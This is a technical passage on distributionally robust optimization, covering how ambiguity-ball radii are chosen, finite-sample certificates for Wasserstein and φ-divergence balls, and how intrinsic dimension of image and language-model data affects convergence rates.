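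The theory behind this is Art Owen's empirical likelihood (1988). Each of the n samples x_i gets a weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1. The product of the weights is the likelihood of the data under the reweighted distribution, and it is largest when every weight is 1/n. The test of whether the true average loss is μ uses the weights with the largest likelihood among those that make the weighted average loss equal to μ. R(μ) is the ratio of that likelihood to the maximum. Owen proved that when μ is the true average, the distribution of −2 ln R(μ) approaches a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom as n grows. The test at η = 0.05 therefore rejects μ if −2 ln R(μ) exceeds 3.84.

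It follows that the test keeps μ exactly when some set of weights has average loss μ and satisfies

−(1/n) · sum over i of ln(n w_i) ≤ 3.84/(2n).

The left-hand side is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, so the condition describes a ball around P_n with radius 3.84/(2n). The test keeps the averages that distributions in this ball can produce. DRO's worst case is the largest of these averages, so it is the upper end of a confidence interval for the average loss.

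For large n, this upper end is the textbook formula. In the approximation that Blanchet, Li and colleagues give for small φ-divergence balls, the adversary raises the average loss by √(2ρ/φ″(1)) · σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across the sample. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the weights are (1 + δ_i)/n, where the δ_i add up to 0, the radius limits the average of δ_i² to about 2ρ/φ″(1), and the average loss changes by the average of δ_i times the loss at x_i. Substituting ρ = φ″(1) × 3.84/(2n) gives

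worst case ≈ average loss on the sample + 1.96 σ/√n.

In the six-axis example, a model that errs on 10 per cent of ten million samples has σ = 0.3, and its certificate is 0.1002 instead of about 0.2.

Papers scale φ differently, so their radii can differ by a factor of two. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, generalise Owen's theory to smooth φ-divergences. They set φ″(1) = 2 and use a radius of 3.84/n, which gives the same ball as Lam's 3.84/(2n) with φ″(1) = 1. Combining Lam's radius with Duchi and colleagues' φ would give a margin of only 1.39 σ/√n, and the two-sided interval would contain the true average about 83 per cent of the time instead of 95. Duchi and colleagues also note that a user who needs only an upper bound can replace 3.84 with 2.71, for a margin of 1.645 σ/√n.

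A ball this small allows for almost no distribution shift. With ten million samples, its radius is about 0.0000002. If 10 per cent of patients at the first hospital are elderly and 12 per cent at the second, the KL divergence between the two age distributions is about 0.002, roughly 10,000 times the radius.

### The smallest ball that makes the true optimum plausible

The same idea works for Wasserstein balls. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, start from the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss under P. They ask how large a ball around P_n must be to contain some distribution, not necessarily P, under which θ* is optimal. This distance is the Wasserstein profile function,

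R_n(θ*) = min over R of { W(R, P_n) : θ* minimises E_R[ℓ(θ, x)] },

and they set the radius to its 1 − η quantile. P itself satisfies the condition, so the profile function is never larger than W(P, P_n).

The radius can be much smaller. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the mean of P, with the squared distance ‖x − θ‖² as the loss. The optimal θ under any distribution is its mean, so the ball must contain a distribution with the same mean as P. Shifting every sample by the difference between the true mean and the sample mean gives the nearest such distribution, so the radius must be at least the length of that shift. For a uniform distribution on the 100-dimensional unit cube and a million samples, the 95 per cent quantile of this length is about 0.0032, whereas coverage requires a radius of at least 2.15.

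Under suitable conditions this length shrinks as 1/√n in any fixed dimension, because θ* has to satisfy a fixed number of equations and sampling error disturbs each by about 1/√n. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy also study what happens when d grows with n. Their example is the square-root lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. They show that it is a DRO problem, and that the weight λ on the penalty is the square root of the radius if one measures transport cost by squared distance. Their analysis gives

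λ = (π/(π − 2)) · z / √n,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability η/(2d). At η = 0.05, going from 100 input variables to a million increases λ by only 57 per cent. In their experiments this choice performed about as well as cross-validation, which has to refit the model for many values of λ.

But the ball is designed to make θ* plausible, and the worst case over it doesn't bound the true average of every loss. For example, the loss at a point could be its distance to the nearest of the million samples in the cube. This loss is 0 at every sample and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its worst case over a ball of radius 0.0032 is at most 0.0032, while its true average is at least 2.15.

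### When the developer chooses the model afterwards

The distance to the nearest sample is an artificial loss, but a model that memorises its training data creates the same problem. Suppose a scan model stores every scan in the sample with its label, and guesses at random on any other scan. It makes no errors on the sample, so its average loss is 0 under every reweighting of the sample, and a φ-divergence ball gives a certificate of 0. Its true error rate is 50 per cent, so any set that contains P has a worst case of at least 50 per cent. The theory for a single average does not apply, because it assumes that the user fixes the loss before seeing the data, and here the loss depends on which scans the model stored.

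Duchi and colleagues partly account for the choice of model by testing a single number, the best achievable loss, min over θ of E_P[ℓ(θ, x)]. They prove that one degree of freedom gives the exact confidence level in the limit if only one θ attains the minimum. If several models tie, their general formula gives a lower level. Suppose ten models are equally good and their losses are uncorrelated. The 95 per cent upper bound on the best achievable loss is too low whenever any one of the ten has a sample loss far enough below its true loss, so the bound holds with a probability of only 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Even when it holds, it bounds the best model's loss, and the model the developer picks may be worse.

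Lam enlarges the ball until the bounds hold for every model in the family simultaneously. He replaces 3.84 with the 95 per cent quantile of the largest of many correlated chi-square variables, one for each model, and estimates the correlations from the sample. In simulations with 20 possible order quantities and continuous demand, all the intervals contained their true values in only 82 to 85 per cent of runs when the threshold was 3.84. The larger threshold raised this to between 93 and 96 per cent.

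For 1,000 models with uncorrelated losses, the threshold would be about 16.4, which roughly doubles the margin but is still tiny compared with the million or so that coverage requires in the six-axis example. But Lam's theorem assumes a fixed family of losses that is simple enough for the central limit theorem to hold for all of them at once, and it does not give a sufficient sample size. The theorem does not cover a family as rich as one that includes a memorising model for every possible sample. Finite-sample bounds with the same 1/√n rate exist, but they also restrict the family of losses.

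A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the model before testing it on fresh samples, since the test then estimates a single average loss. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* objects that splitting the data this way leaves only part of the sample for training, and that the usual confidence interval can be badly wrong unless the test set is impractically large.

Rare disasters can make a certificate fail more often than its nominal failure probability. Suppose a fixed model makes a disastrous error on one scan in 1,000, and the developer tests it on 1,000 fresh scans. The developer has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. In that case every observed loss is 0, and so is the worst case over reweightings. A certificate with a nominal failure probability of a few per cent therefore fails 37 per cent of the time. The chi-square approximation is accurate only when the test set is large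 enough to contain many disasters.

### The smallest bound that is still valid

The arguments for the coverage radius and Lam's radius both start from an ambiguity set and derive what it guarantees. In *From Data to Decisions* (2017), Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn start from the guarantee and derive the set. They consider every rule that turns a sample into a decision and a predicted loss, when the data can take m known values. They require that the probability of the true loss exceeding the prediction falls at least as fast as exp(−rn), whatever P is. They prove that, of the rules that meet this requirement, the one with the lowest predictions is DRO over the distributions R for which the KL divergence of P_n from R is at most r.

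The proof uses large deviations theory, the study of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. By Sanov's theorem, if the true distribution is R, the probability of a sample that looks like P_n is roughly exp(−n · KL(P_n, R)). For a distribution outside the ball, this probability is below exp(−rn), so the rule can safely leave that distribution out. If the rule left out a distribution inside the ball, it would fail too often when that distribution was the true one.

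This ball also handles the unseen disaster correctly, because it includes distributions that are not reweightings of the test scans. If none of the 1,000 scans produced a disaster, the divergence of P_n from a distribution with disaster rate f is −ln(1 − f), so the ball contains distributions with disaster rates up to 1 − exp(−r). Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 0.003 on the disaster rate, the same as the exact binomial confidence limit. This requires the developer to include a disaster among the possible outcomes.

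When r is fixed, the optimal ball doesn't shrink as n grows, and Kuhn and colleagues point out in their survey that the predicted loss never converges to the true one. Letting the permitted failure probability fall more slowly than exponentially restores convergence. *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* (2021) derives the best rule for each speed. If the failure probability must fall faster than exponentially, the best rule is classical robust optimization against the worst outcome. At an exponential speed, it is DRO with a KL ball, and at slower speeds it is the average loss plus a penalty based on the variance, as in Lam's expansion.

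All these results describe the limit of large n with m fixed, and they omit factors that grow more slowly than an exponential. The standard finite-sample version of Sanov's bound includes one such factor, (n + 1)^m. With two outcomes, such as disaster and no disaster, it makes little difference for large n. With a million cells and ten million samples, cancelling it would require r to be about 1.6, which would raise the certificate of a model with a 10 per cent error rate to 0.88. The factor is crude, since the chi-square approximation gives a radius of 0.05 for the same cells. A developer who wants a guarantee for every loss needs all million cells, but one who has fixed a single loss in advance can group the outcomes by their loss and may need only two.

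## Smaller radii for restricted families of losses

Coverage makes the certificate valid for every loss, including ones no developer would use, such as the distance to the nearest sample. A developer who has settled on one architecture needs valid bounds only for the losses its models can produce. Several authors therefore fix a family of losses before looking at the data and work out how large the radius must be for the certificates to hold simultaneously for every loss in the family. For many families, the radius can shrink as 1/√n in any dimension, although the constant may be very large.

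The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem shows how much a family can save. Suppose that no loss in the family has a Lipschitz constant above 1, and that the developer adds ρ to each average loss on the sample. All the resulting bounds hold if ρ is at least

max over ℓ in the family of (E_P[ℓ] − E_{P_n}[ℓ]).

If the family contains every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, this maximum is W(P, P_n), so the developer needs the same radius as for coverage. If the family contains a single loss, the maximum is the sampling error of one average, which shrinks as 1/√n. Families of models lie between these extremes.

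### Robustness as a penalty on variation

For balls of radius ρ in the Wasserstein distance W, the adversary's gain over the sample average is at most ρL, where L is the loss's Lipschitz constant. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that the gain equals ρL when the data space is unbounded and the loss keeps increasing at its steepest rate arbitrarily far out. The adversary then moves a tiny amount of probability very far.

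Many results use W₂, the square root of the least average squared distance, which makes long moves expensive. Here the adversary does better to move every point a little, and to move points further where the loss is steeper. The gain is then

ρ · √(E_{P_n}[‖∇ℓ‖²]), give or take Hρ²,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data point and H is the Lipschitz constant of that gradient. Gao calls both L and the root-mean-square gradient the "variation" of the loss. For small ρ, DRO is nearly the same as ordinary training with a penalty of ρ times the variation, so it favours models whose loss changes little when the data do.

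The gradient formula is only an approximation for small ρ. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, points out that the bound ρL is often too cautious, while the gradient formula is not an upper bound on the worst case. For example, a loss that is flat at every sample but steep a short distance away has a gradient penalty of 0. Chu instead uses Δ(t), the largest rise in loss from moving any sample by at most t. For a ball in W, the adversary's gain is at most C(ρ), where C is the smallest concave function that lies on or above Δ.

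This gives a bound even when the loss counts errors and so has an infinite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the adversary cannot change labels, and every scan that the model labels correctly lies at least 0.5 from any input it would get wrong. Then Δ is 0 at distances below 0.5 and at most 1 from 0.5 up, so C(ρ) is at most ρ/0.5. A radius of 0.05 therefore adds at most 0.10 to the error rate.

### One bound for the whole family

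Gao's main theorem states that, with high probability, every model in the family satisfies

E_P[ℓ(θ, x)] ≤ max over R in B_ρ(P_n) of E_R[ℓ(θ, x)] + ε_n,

where ρ is of order 1/√n and the remainder ε_n is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof first bounds the sampling error of one loss, then extends the bound to the family, and finally replaces the penalty on variation with DRO's worst case.

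For one loss, Gao assumes that P satisfies a transportation-information inequality, which means that for some constant τ,

W(R, P) ≤ √(τ · KL(R, P)) for every distribution R.

In words, a distribution that lies far from P in Wasserstein distance must also have a large KL divergence from it. Sanov's theorem shows why this helps. The probability that the sample average falls short of the true average by ε or more is at most exp(−nK), where K is the smallest KL(R, P) among distributions R whose average loss is at least ε below P's. (For a single average, this holds at every sample size without the factor (n + 1)^m.) Any such R lies at least ε/L from P, so K is at least ε²/(τL²). Setting exp(−nε²/(τL²)) equal to η gives

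ε = L · √(τ ln(1/η) / n).

The sampling error is therefore at most ρL with probability 1 − η, where ρ = √(τ ln(1/η)/n). Gao's own proof uses a different method that also covers W₂.

For the uniform distribution on the unit cube, the inequality holds with τ = 1/π in every dimension. With a million samples and η = 0.05, the radius ρ is 0.00098. Coverage requires a radius of at least 2.15 when d = 100, which is about 2,200 times larger. For a loss with a Lipschitz constant of 2, the margin is 0.002.

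Dividing η by the number of losses is enough to cover a finite family. For 1,000 losses, this raises ρ from 0.00098 to 0.0018. Covering an infinite family requires a measure of its size, and Gao uses two such measures.

The covering number N(r) is the smallest number of parameter vectors such that every vector in the parameter set lies within r of one of them. Gao applies the finite bound to a grid of N(1/n) vectors. If the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, each remaining model has nearly the same average loss as its nearest grid point, and the difference, of order 1/n, goes into the remainder. For k parameters in a set of diameter B, the logarithm of N(1/n) is at most k ln(1 + 2Bn), which leads to

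ρ = √(τ (ln(1/η) + k ln(1 + 2Bn)) / n).

Apart from the logarithm, this radius scales as √(k/n). For linear functions on the 100-dimensional cube with weight vectors of length at most 1, k = 100 and B = 2, and a million samples give a radius of 0.022. With a billion parameters and the same τ, B and n, the formula gives a radius of about 70, which exceeds the cube's diameter of 10.

The other measure, Rademacher complexity, depends on how well the losses in the family can match random signs, not on the number of parameters. Each of the n samples x_i gets an independent sign s_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each draw of the signs, some loss ℓ in the family gives the largest average of s_i ℓ(x_i), and the complexity is the mean of this largest value over all draws. A single fixed loss has a complexity of 0, because the signs cancel on average. A family that can match any pattern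 of signs, with a loss of 1 at each plus and 0 at each minus, has a complexity of ½ for every n, as a family of memorising models does.

Gao uses a local version of the complexity, restricted to losses whose squared variation is at most r, including larger losses scaled down to fit. The proof uses the level r* at which an upper bound on this local complexity equals r. The radius is then 2√(τt/n) + √(4r* + 2/n), and the remainder is 4r* + 2/n. The failure probability is e^(−t) times a factor of order ln n. If r* is of order 1/n, the radius is of order 1/√n and the remainder is of order 1/n, as promised.

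For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most 1, r* is E_P[‖x‖²]/n. On the 100-dimensional cube centred at the origin, this gives a radius of about 0.009 and a remainder of 0.00004. Gao describes the result for linear models as independent of dimension, but that requires E_P[‖x‖²] to stay bounded as d grows, and on the unit cube E_P[‖x‖²] is d/12.

The last step is to replace ρ times the variation with the worst case over the ball. When the two are equal, the replacement changes nothing. For W₂, they differ by a term of order ρ², which is added to the remainder. When the adversary can achieve only a fraction of ρL, the developer has to enlarge the radius. Gao works this out for a seller who pays h for each unsold unit and b for each unit of unmet demand. The adversary is guaranteed to achieve only a fraction min(h, b)/max(h, b) of ρL, so Gao multiplies the radius by max(h, b)/min(h,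 b).

### Bounds without a remainder

Because of the remainder, DRO's worst-case loss alone is not quite an upper bound on the true loss. Gao removes the remainder for linear models whose weight vectors have length at least c by raising the radius from ρ to ρ + ε_n/c. These models all have enough variation for the extra penalty from the larger radius to cover the remainder.

In 2023, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, extended this to general smooth losses. They require the average of ‖∇ℓ‖² under P to stay above some positive number across the family. Their proof uses the dual form of the adversary's problem,

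worst case = min over λ ≥ 0 of ( λρ² + E_{P_n}[ max over x′ of (ℓ(x′) − λ‖x − x′‖²) ] ).

One can think of λ as the price per unit of squared distance that makes the adversary spend exactly its budget. Sampling error in the second term, divided by λ, has the same effect as a cut in ρ². If λ could be close to 0, a small sampling error could wipe out the whole budget. Azizian and colleagues show that λ is at least of order 1/ρ, so the cut is at most ρρ_n, for some ρ_n of order 1/√n. The sampling error therefore reduces the radius and leaves no separate term. With high probability, the worst case around P_n is at least E_Q[ℓ] for every loss in the family and every Q with

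W₂(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρ_n).

Taking Q = P gives a certificate for the true average loss.

The radius must also stay below about half of a critical radius. At the critical radius, the adversary can move all of P to the points where some loss in the family is largest. DRO then only guards against the worst point for that loss, and more data would not help.

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, drop the smoothness requirement, so their theorem covers networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, input) and have a kink at 0. They assume that the data space and the family of losses are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that the critical radius is positive. The last condition rules out any model whose loss is at its maximum on all of P, such as a model with constant loss.

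| Result | Losses | Data and P | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Lipschitz, or with Lipschitz gradient for W₂; family of limited complexity | P satisfies a transportation-information inequality | Order 1/n |
| Azizian and colleagues | Twice differentiable with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives; average squared gradient bounded away from 0 | Compact, convex data space; P stays away from its edge | None |
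| Le and Malick | Continuous; compact family of limited complexity | Compact data space; positive critical radius | None |

An exact bound can still have a very large radius. Le and Malick require ρ > α/√n, where α contains the term

48 (M + 1/λ_low)(I + 2/λ_low).

M is the largest absolute loss, I measures the family's complexity, and λ_low is a lower bound on the adversary's penalty. Le and Malick estimate that λ_low ≥ 0.034 for logistic regression with weight vectors of length 1 and inputs in a ball of diameter 1. With that value, α is about 88,000 even if I is set to 0. A million samples then give a radius of 88, although no two inputs are more than 1 apart. The radius does not fall below 1 until n passes seven billion. Le and Malick list the constants among the limitations of their work and expect that using the structure of particular models would improve them. For deep networks, they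 prove that λ_low is positive but do not estimate it.

### How fast the radius should shrink

Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study the limit of large n with d fixed. Sampling error changes the average loss by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss, and DRO adds about ρ times the variation. The effect of DRO depends on which of these is larger:

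- If ρ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the penalty becomes negligible next to the sampling error, and DRO behaves like ordinary training.
- If ρ = β/√n for some constant β, the penalty and the sampling error are of the same order. DRO then adds a predictable bias towards models with low variation.
- If ρ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the penalty dominates, and DRO overstates the best achievable loss by about ρ times the variation of the best model.

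For a loss with σ = 0.3 and a variation of 2, a million samples give a sampling error of about 0.0003. A radius of 1/n adds 0.000002 to the sample average, a radius of 1/√n adds 0.002, and a radius of n^(−1/100), the coverage rate for d = 100, would add about 1.7. When ρ = β/√n, a fixed model's certificate fails if the sample average is too low by more than 2β/√n. A failure rate of 5 per cent therefore requires β = 1.645 × 0.3/2, or about 0.25.

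For smooth φ-divergences, the penalty is proportional to √ρ, so the balance occurs at a radius of order 1/n, the order that Lam uses. Total variation is an exception because its φ has a kink at 1, so the balance occurs at a radius of order 1/√n.

Blanchet and Shapiro observe that a radius chosen so that the ball contains P will typically make the penalty dominate. They recommend such a radius only to users who expect deployment conditions to differ from the sample by more than ordinary statistical noise.

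### What the smaller radius gives up

In high dimensions the smaller ball does not contain P, so the certificate does not cover losses outside the family, such as the losses of a new architecture or a measure of harm that safety staff devise later.

The guarantee also depends on properties of P that can't be confirmed from the sample. For W, the transportation-information inequality amounts to a light-tail condition much like the one behind the coverage radius, requiring the average of exp(a‖x‖²) to be finite for some a > 0. Known bounds on the data are again enough, because the inequality then holds with τ equal to twice the squared diameter. But for the 100-dimensional cube, this raises τ from 1/π to 200 and the radius for a single loss from 0.001 to 0.024.

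The inequality for W₂ is harder to satisfy, and it fails when the data fall into separate clusters. Suppose half of all scans show hands and half show feet, with an empty gap of distance 1 between the two groups. A model's loss is 0 on and near the hands and 1 on and near the feet. The true average is 0.5, and with a million samples the sample average typically misses it by about 0.0005. With a W₂ radius of 0.001, the adversary can move only about a millionth of the probability from hands to feet, so the certificate exceeds the sample average by a few millionths at most and fails almost half the time. Under W, the same radius would let the adversary move a thousandth of the probability, and the certificate would fail only about 2 per cent of the time.

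Family complexity is a further difficulty, and Gao's example of a neural network shows how large the constants can become. The network has one hidden layer of m units, the rows of its hidden weight matrix are orthonormal, and its output weight vector w has length at most B. For W₂, Gao's radius has the leading term

(S / (s√a)) · √(8m · E_P[‖x‖²] / n).

Here S and s are the largest and smallest slopes of the loss as the network's output changes. The constant a, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the hidden units respond to the input. For the logistic loss, the slope is 1 minus the probability the network gives the correct label. So s is tiny if even one network in the family gives some label a probability near 1 on even one input.

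With m = d = 100, the centred unit cube, B = 1 and hidden units that respond linearly (so a = 1), the network can assign a probability of up to 99.3 per cent to the correct label, which makes s 0.0067. For a million samples the leading term is 12.2, more than the cube's diameter of 10. Gao's theorem does not apply at that sample size, because it requires another constant, proportional to √m/(s²√n), to be small, which takes about 3 × 10^12 samples. The radius would then be about 0.01, so the 1/√n rate does help, but only at sample sizes that few developers could reach. Halving s multiplies the required sample size by 16. A further constant contains 1/‖w‖, so the family must also exclude networks with very small output weights.

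Chu derives a worst-case bound that does not require the family's standard complexity to be small, and suggests that it may suit some networks with more parameters than data points. But the bound's radius is again of order n^(−1/d).

Even where the constants are small, a radius of 0.001 covers almost no distribution shift. If a second hospital's scanner raises each of 100 pixel values by 0.0001 of the full range, every scan moves by √100 × 0.0001 = 0.001, the whole radius. A rise of 1 per cent of the range would move every scan by 0.1, which is 100 times the radius.

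The developer can choose a larger radius to allow for shift, and the newer theorems show that sampling error then takes up little of it. In the result of Azizian and colleagues, if ρ = 0.05 and ρ_n = 0.001, the certificate covers every Q within √(0.05 × 0.049) ≈ 0.0495 of P. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, also keep the radius fixed as n grows, to protect models against attackers who alter inputs. For losses between 0 and 1 and a million samples, the smallest worst-case loss around P_n understates the smallest worst-case loss around P by at most 0.0012 plus a term for the family's complexity, with 95 per cent probability.

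These theorems take the fixed radius as given. Blanchet and colleagues note that choosing a radius to protect against shift is "not purely a statistical problem", because it also depends on how much risk the user will accept from changes that past data do not reveal.

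## Which dimension sets the rate

Restricting the losses is one way to avoid the n^(−1/d) rate, but d may also overstate the dimension that matters. A scan with 1,000 pixels has 1,000 coordinates, but scans of real patients may vary in far fewer ways, and the volume argument behind the slow rate applies only when P has a density in the full space. Many researchers therefore hold that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension k, the number of directions in which the data vary.

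Suppose P is uniform on the unit cube in 10 of 1,000 coordinates, and the other 990 never change. Those 990 add nothing to any distance, so W(P, P_n) is the same as it would be with ten coordinates. For a million samples, the volume argument gives a lower bound of 0.21, compared with 7.6 if P were uniform on the 1,000-dimensional cube.

### Counting the balls that cover the data

Weed and Bach extend this to curved surfaces and irregular sets. Let N(ε, τ) be the smallest number of balls of diameter ε that together hold at least 1 − τ of P's probability. For a uniform distribution on a k-dimensional cube, halving ε multiplies this number by about 2^k. The dimension of P at scale ε is therefore

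ln N(ε, τ) / ln(1/ε).

Weed and Bach define two limits of this quantity. For the lower Wasserstein dimension, ε goes to 0 with τ fixed, and then τ goes to 0. For the upper one, τ shrinks as a power of ε as ε goes to 0. They prove that the average of W(P, P_n) is at most a constant times n^(−1/s) for every s above the upper dimension, and that W(P, P_n) is at least a constant times n^(−1/t) for every t below the lower one. If P has a density on a smooth k-dimensional surface with k > 2, both dimensions equal k, so the number of coordinates does not affect the rate.

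Real data rarely lie exactly on a surface. The slightest noise in all 1,000 coordinates gives P a density in the full space, and the rate in the limit is then n^(−1/1000). But the faster rate can hold for a long time first, because balls much wider than the noise cover the thickened surface about as easily as the surface itself. Suppose that the data space has diameter 1, that every data point lies within ε of a k-dimensional set, and that (3r)^(−k) balls of diameter r can cover this set for every r up to 1/27. Weed and Bach show that for n up to (3ε)^(−k), the average of W(P, P_n) is at most C n^(−1/k), where

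C = 27 × (2 + 1/(3^(k/2 − 1) − 1)).

When k = 10 and the noise has size ε = 0.1, the guaranteed fast phase ends at about 170,000 samples. It ends at 1.7 × 10^8 samples when ε = 0.05 and at 1.7 × 10^15 when ε = 0.01, which is more samples than any developer will have.

The constant C makes this bound too large to give usable radii. For k = 10, C is about 54, so the bound exceeds the diameter of the space until n reaches 2 × 10^17. At the largest n the theorem allows, the bound equals 163ε, so it is vacuous for every allowed n unless ε is below about 0.006.

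The cube gives a more realistic idea of when noise matters. If each of the 990 constant coordinates has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the noise in two data points typically differs by √(2 × 990) × 0.001 ≈ 0.044. This difference is at right angles to the distance of 0.21 between a point and its nearest sample along the cube, so the total distance is only about 0.215. With a standard deviation of 0.005, the noise contributes 0.22, about as much as the distance along the cube. More samples would reduce the distance along the cube but would hardly reduce the part due to noise. Even at the lower noise level, no sample of realistic size would bring W(P, P_n) much below 0.04.

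Convergence is faster when the data are clustered. If P lies in m balls of radius Δ, Weed and Bach bound the average of W(P, P_n) by 12√(m/n) for n up to m/(4Δ²), regardless of the number of coordinates. With 100 clusters of radius 0.01, the bound holds up to 250,000 samples, where it equals 0.24. A radius of 0.24 is large in a space of diameter 1, but it is not vacuous, and collecting that many samples is feasible.

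### Measured dimensions and the samples they imply

The TWO-NN estimator, a common way to estimate k, uses the distances from each data point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant nearby, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds u with probability u^(−k). The median ratio is therefore about 1.07 when k = 10 and 1.017 when k = 40. The estimate is the k that best fits the observed ratios. TWO-NN tends to underestimate k when k is large, because even the nearest neighbours are then not very near.

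*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) corrects for this by comparing the distances to neighbours and the angles between them with those in simulated samples of known dimension. The method has four variants, which agree closely on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection but not on photographs, partly because images differ in contrast, which distorts the angles.

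For language models, researchers usually apply such estimators to the vector of numbers that a layer computes for a token. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TWO-NN estimates that peak at 19 to 22 in six models whose vectors have 768 to 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates from 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses the last token of 100-word passages from the Wikitext corpus, in five batches of 10,000. In every model tested, the vectors have more than 3,500 coordinates, and the estimate peaks in the middle layers but stays orders of magnitude below that number.

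The last column of the table gives the minimum sample size implied by each estimate. With fewer samples, a ball around P_n whose radius is a tenth of the typical distance between two data points cannot contain P. These sizes come from the volume argument, assuming the data is uniform on a cube of the estimated dimension.

| Data and estimator | Estimated k | Least n |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit 3, TWO-NN | 15 | 10^12 |
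| MNIST digit 3, calibrated | 20 | 9 × 10^15 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of birds, TWO-NN | 26 | 4 × 10^20 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of birds, calibrated | 16 to 34 | 6 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^26 |
| ImageNet photographs of butterflies, TWO-NN | 36 | 3 × 10^28 |
| ImageNet photographs of butterflies, calibrated | 22 to 59 | 3 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^46 |
| Six language models, peak TWO-NN | 19 to 22 | 10^15 to 3 × 10^17 |
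| Language models in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | 5 to 38 | 10^4 to 10^30 |

For 1,000 coordinates that all vary independently, the same calculation gives about 10^774 samples. Low intrinsic dimension reduces this number enormously, but rarely enough to make sampling feasible. Only the low end of the last range is feasible, and halving the radius would multiply every entry by roughly 2^k. Real data are not uniform, however, and a distribution concentrated on a small part of its surface would need fewer samples.

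The dimension estimates are also in doubt. Huang and colleagues note that methods based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, estimate that single MNIST digits have 66 to 152 dimensions. At 66 dimensions, the smallest n would exceed 10^51.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the usual estimators do not track the dimension of a network's internal vectors. A map with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot raise the dimension of its data, and almost all network layers are such maps. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of nearly every network examined. In the three language models they tested, distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts from layer to layer, so the ratios between these distances move towards 1, which raises the estimates. The estimates closely follow a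 measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting them that way.

They also point out that the exact dimension of a language model's vectors is 0, because finite token sequences can produce only a countable set of points. A dimension of 0 would imply a very fast rate, but Weed and Bach's bound for m separate points, 12√(m/n), is uninformative until n is well above m, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. A certificate depends on how many balls of about the size of its radius are needed to cover P, and the dimension in the limit can be far higher or lower than that number suggests.

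A developer who wants to rely on a small k needs an upper limit on it that holds with known confidence. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, estimate k from the rate itself. They measure the Wasserstein distance between two independent samples of size n, then between two samples of size αn, and compute

k ≈ ln α / (ln W_n − ln W_αn),

where W_n and W_αn are the two distances. For k = 20, doubling the sample lowers the distance by only 3.4 per cent. Their method comes with a finite-sample guarantee, but the required sample grows exponentially with k, which they think is probably unavoidable. The guarantee also assumes that there is no noise off the surface. With such noise, any estimator that is correct in the limit must eventually return the full number of coordinates.

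### Distances with fewer test functions

A developer can also change the distance instead of the data. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in averages over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Using a smaller set of test functions gives a weaker distance, which is never larger and often shrinks faster as the sample grows.

Block and colleagues show that the rate depends on how smooth the test functions are. If the functions have roughly β bounded derivatives, the sampling error shrinks as n^(−β/k) when β is below k/2, and as n^(−1/2) when β is above k/2. For k = 20, the rate is n^(−1/20) with one derivative, n^(−1/4) with five and n^(−1/2) with more than ten.

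The weaker distance gives a tight certificate only for losses in its family of test functions. Two distributions can be close in this distance and still have very different average losses if the loss is outside the family. By the coverage argument, a ball in the weaker distance that contains P still gives a valid worst case for every loss. But the ball also contains many distributions that are far from P_n in Wasserstein distance, so for a loss outside the family the worst case may be close to the largest possible loss.

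**Projections.** A linear model's loss depends on the data only through one weighted sum of the coordinates. For such losses it is enough to compare P and P_n after projecting them onto a line, and to take the largest Wasserstein distance over all lines. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, study the general version,

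S_k(R, R′) = max over U of W(UR, UR′),

where U projects the data onto k perpendicular directions and UR is the distribution of the projected data. (Here k is a property of the loss, not of the data.) The sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/k) for k > 2 and as n^(−1/2) for k = 1 or 2, up to logarithms and a factor that grows as a power of d. That factor cannot disappear, because an error of order √(d/n) is unavoidable. For 100 coordinates with unit variance and a million samples, √(d/n) is 0.01.

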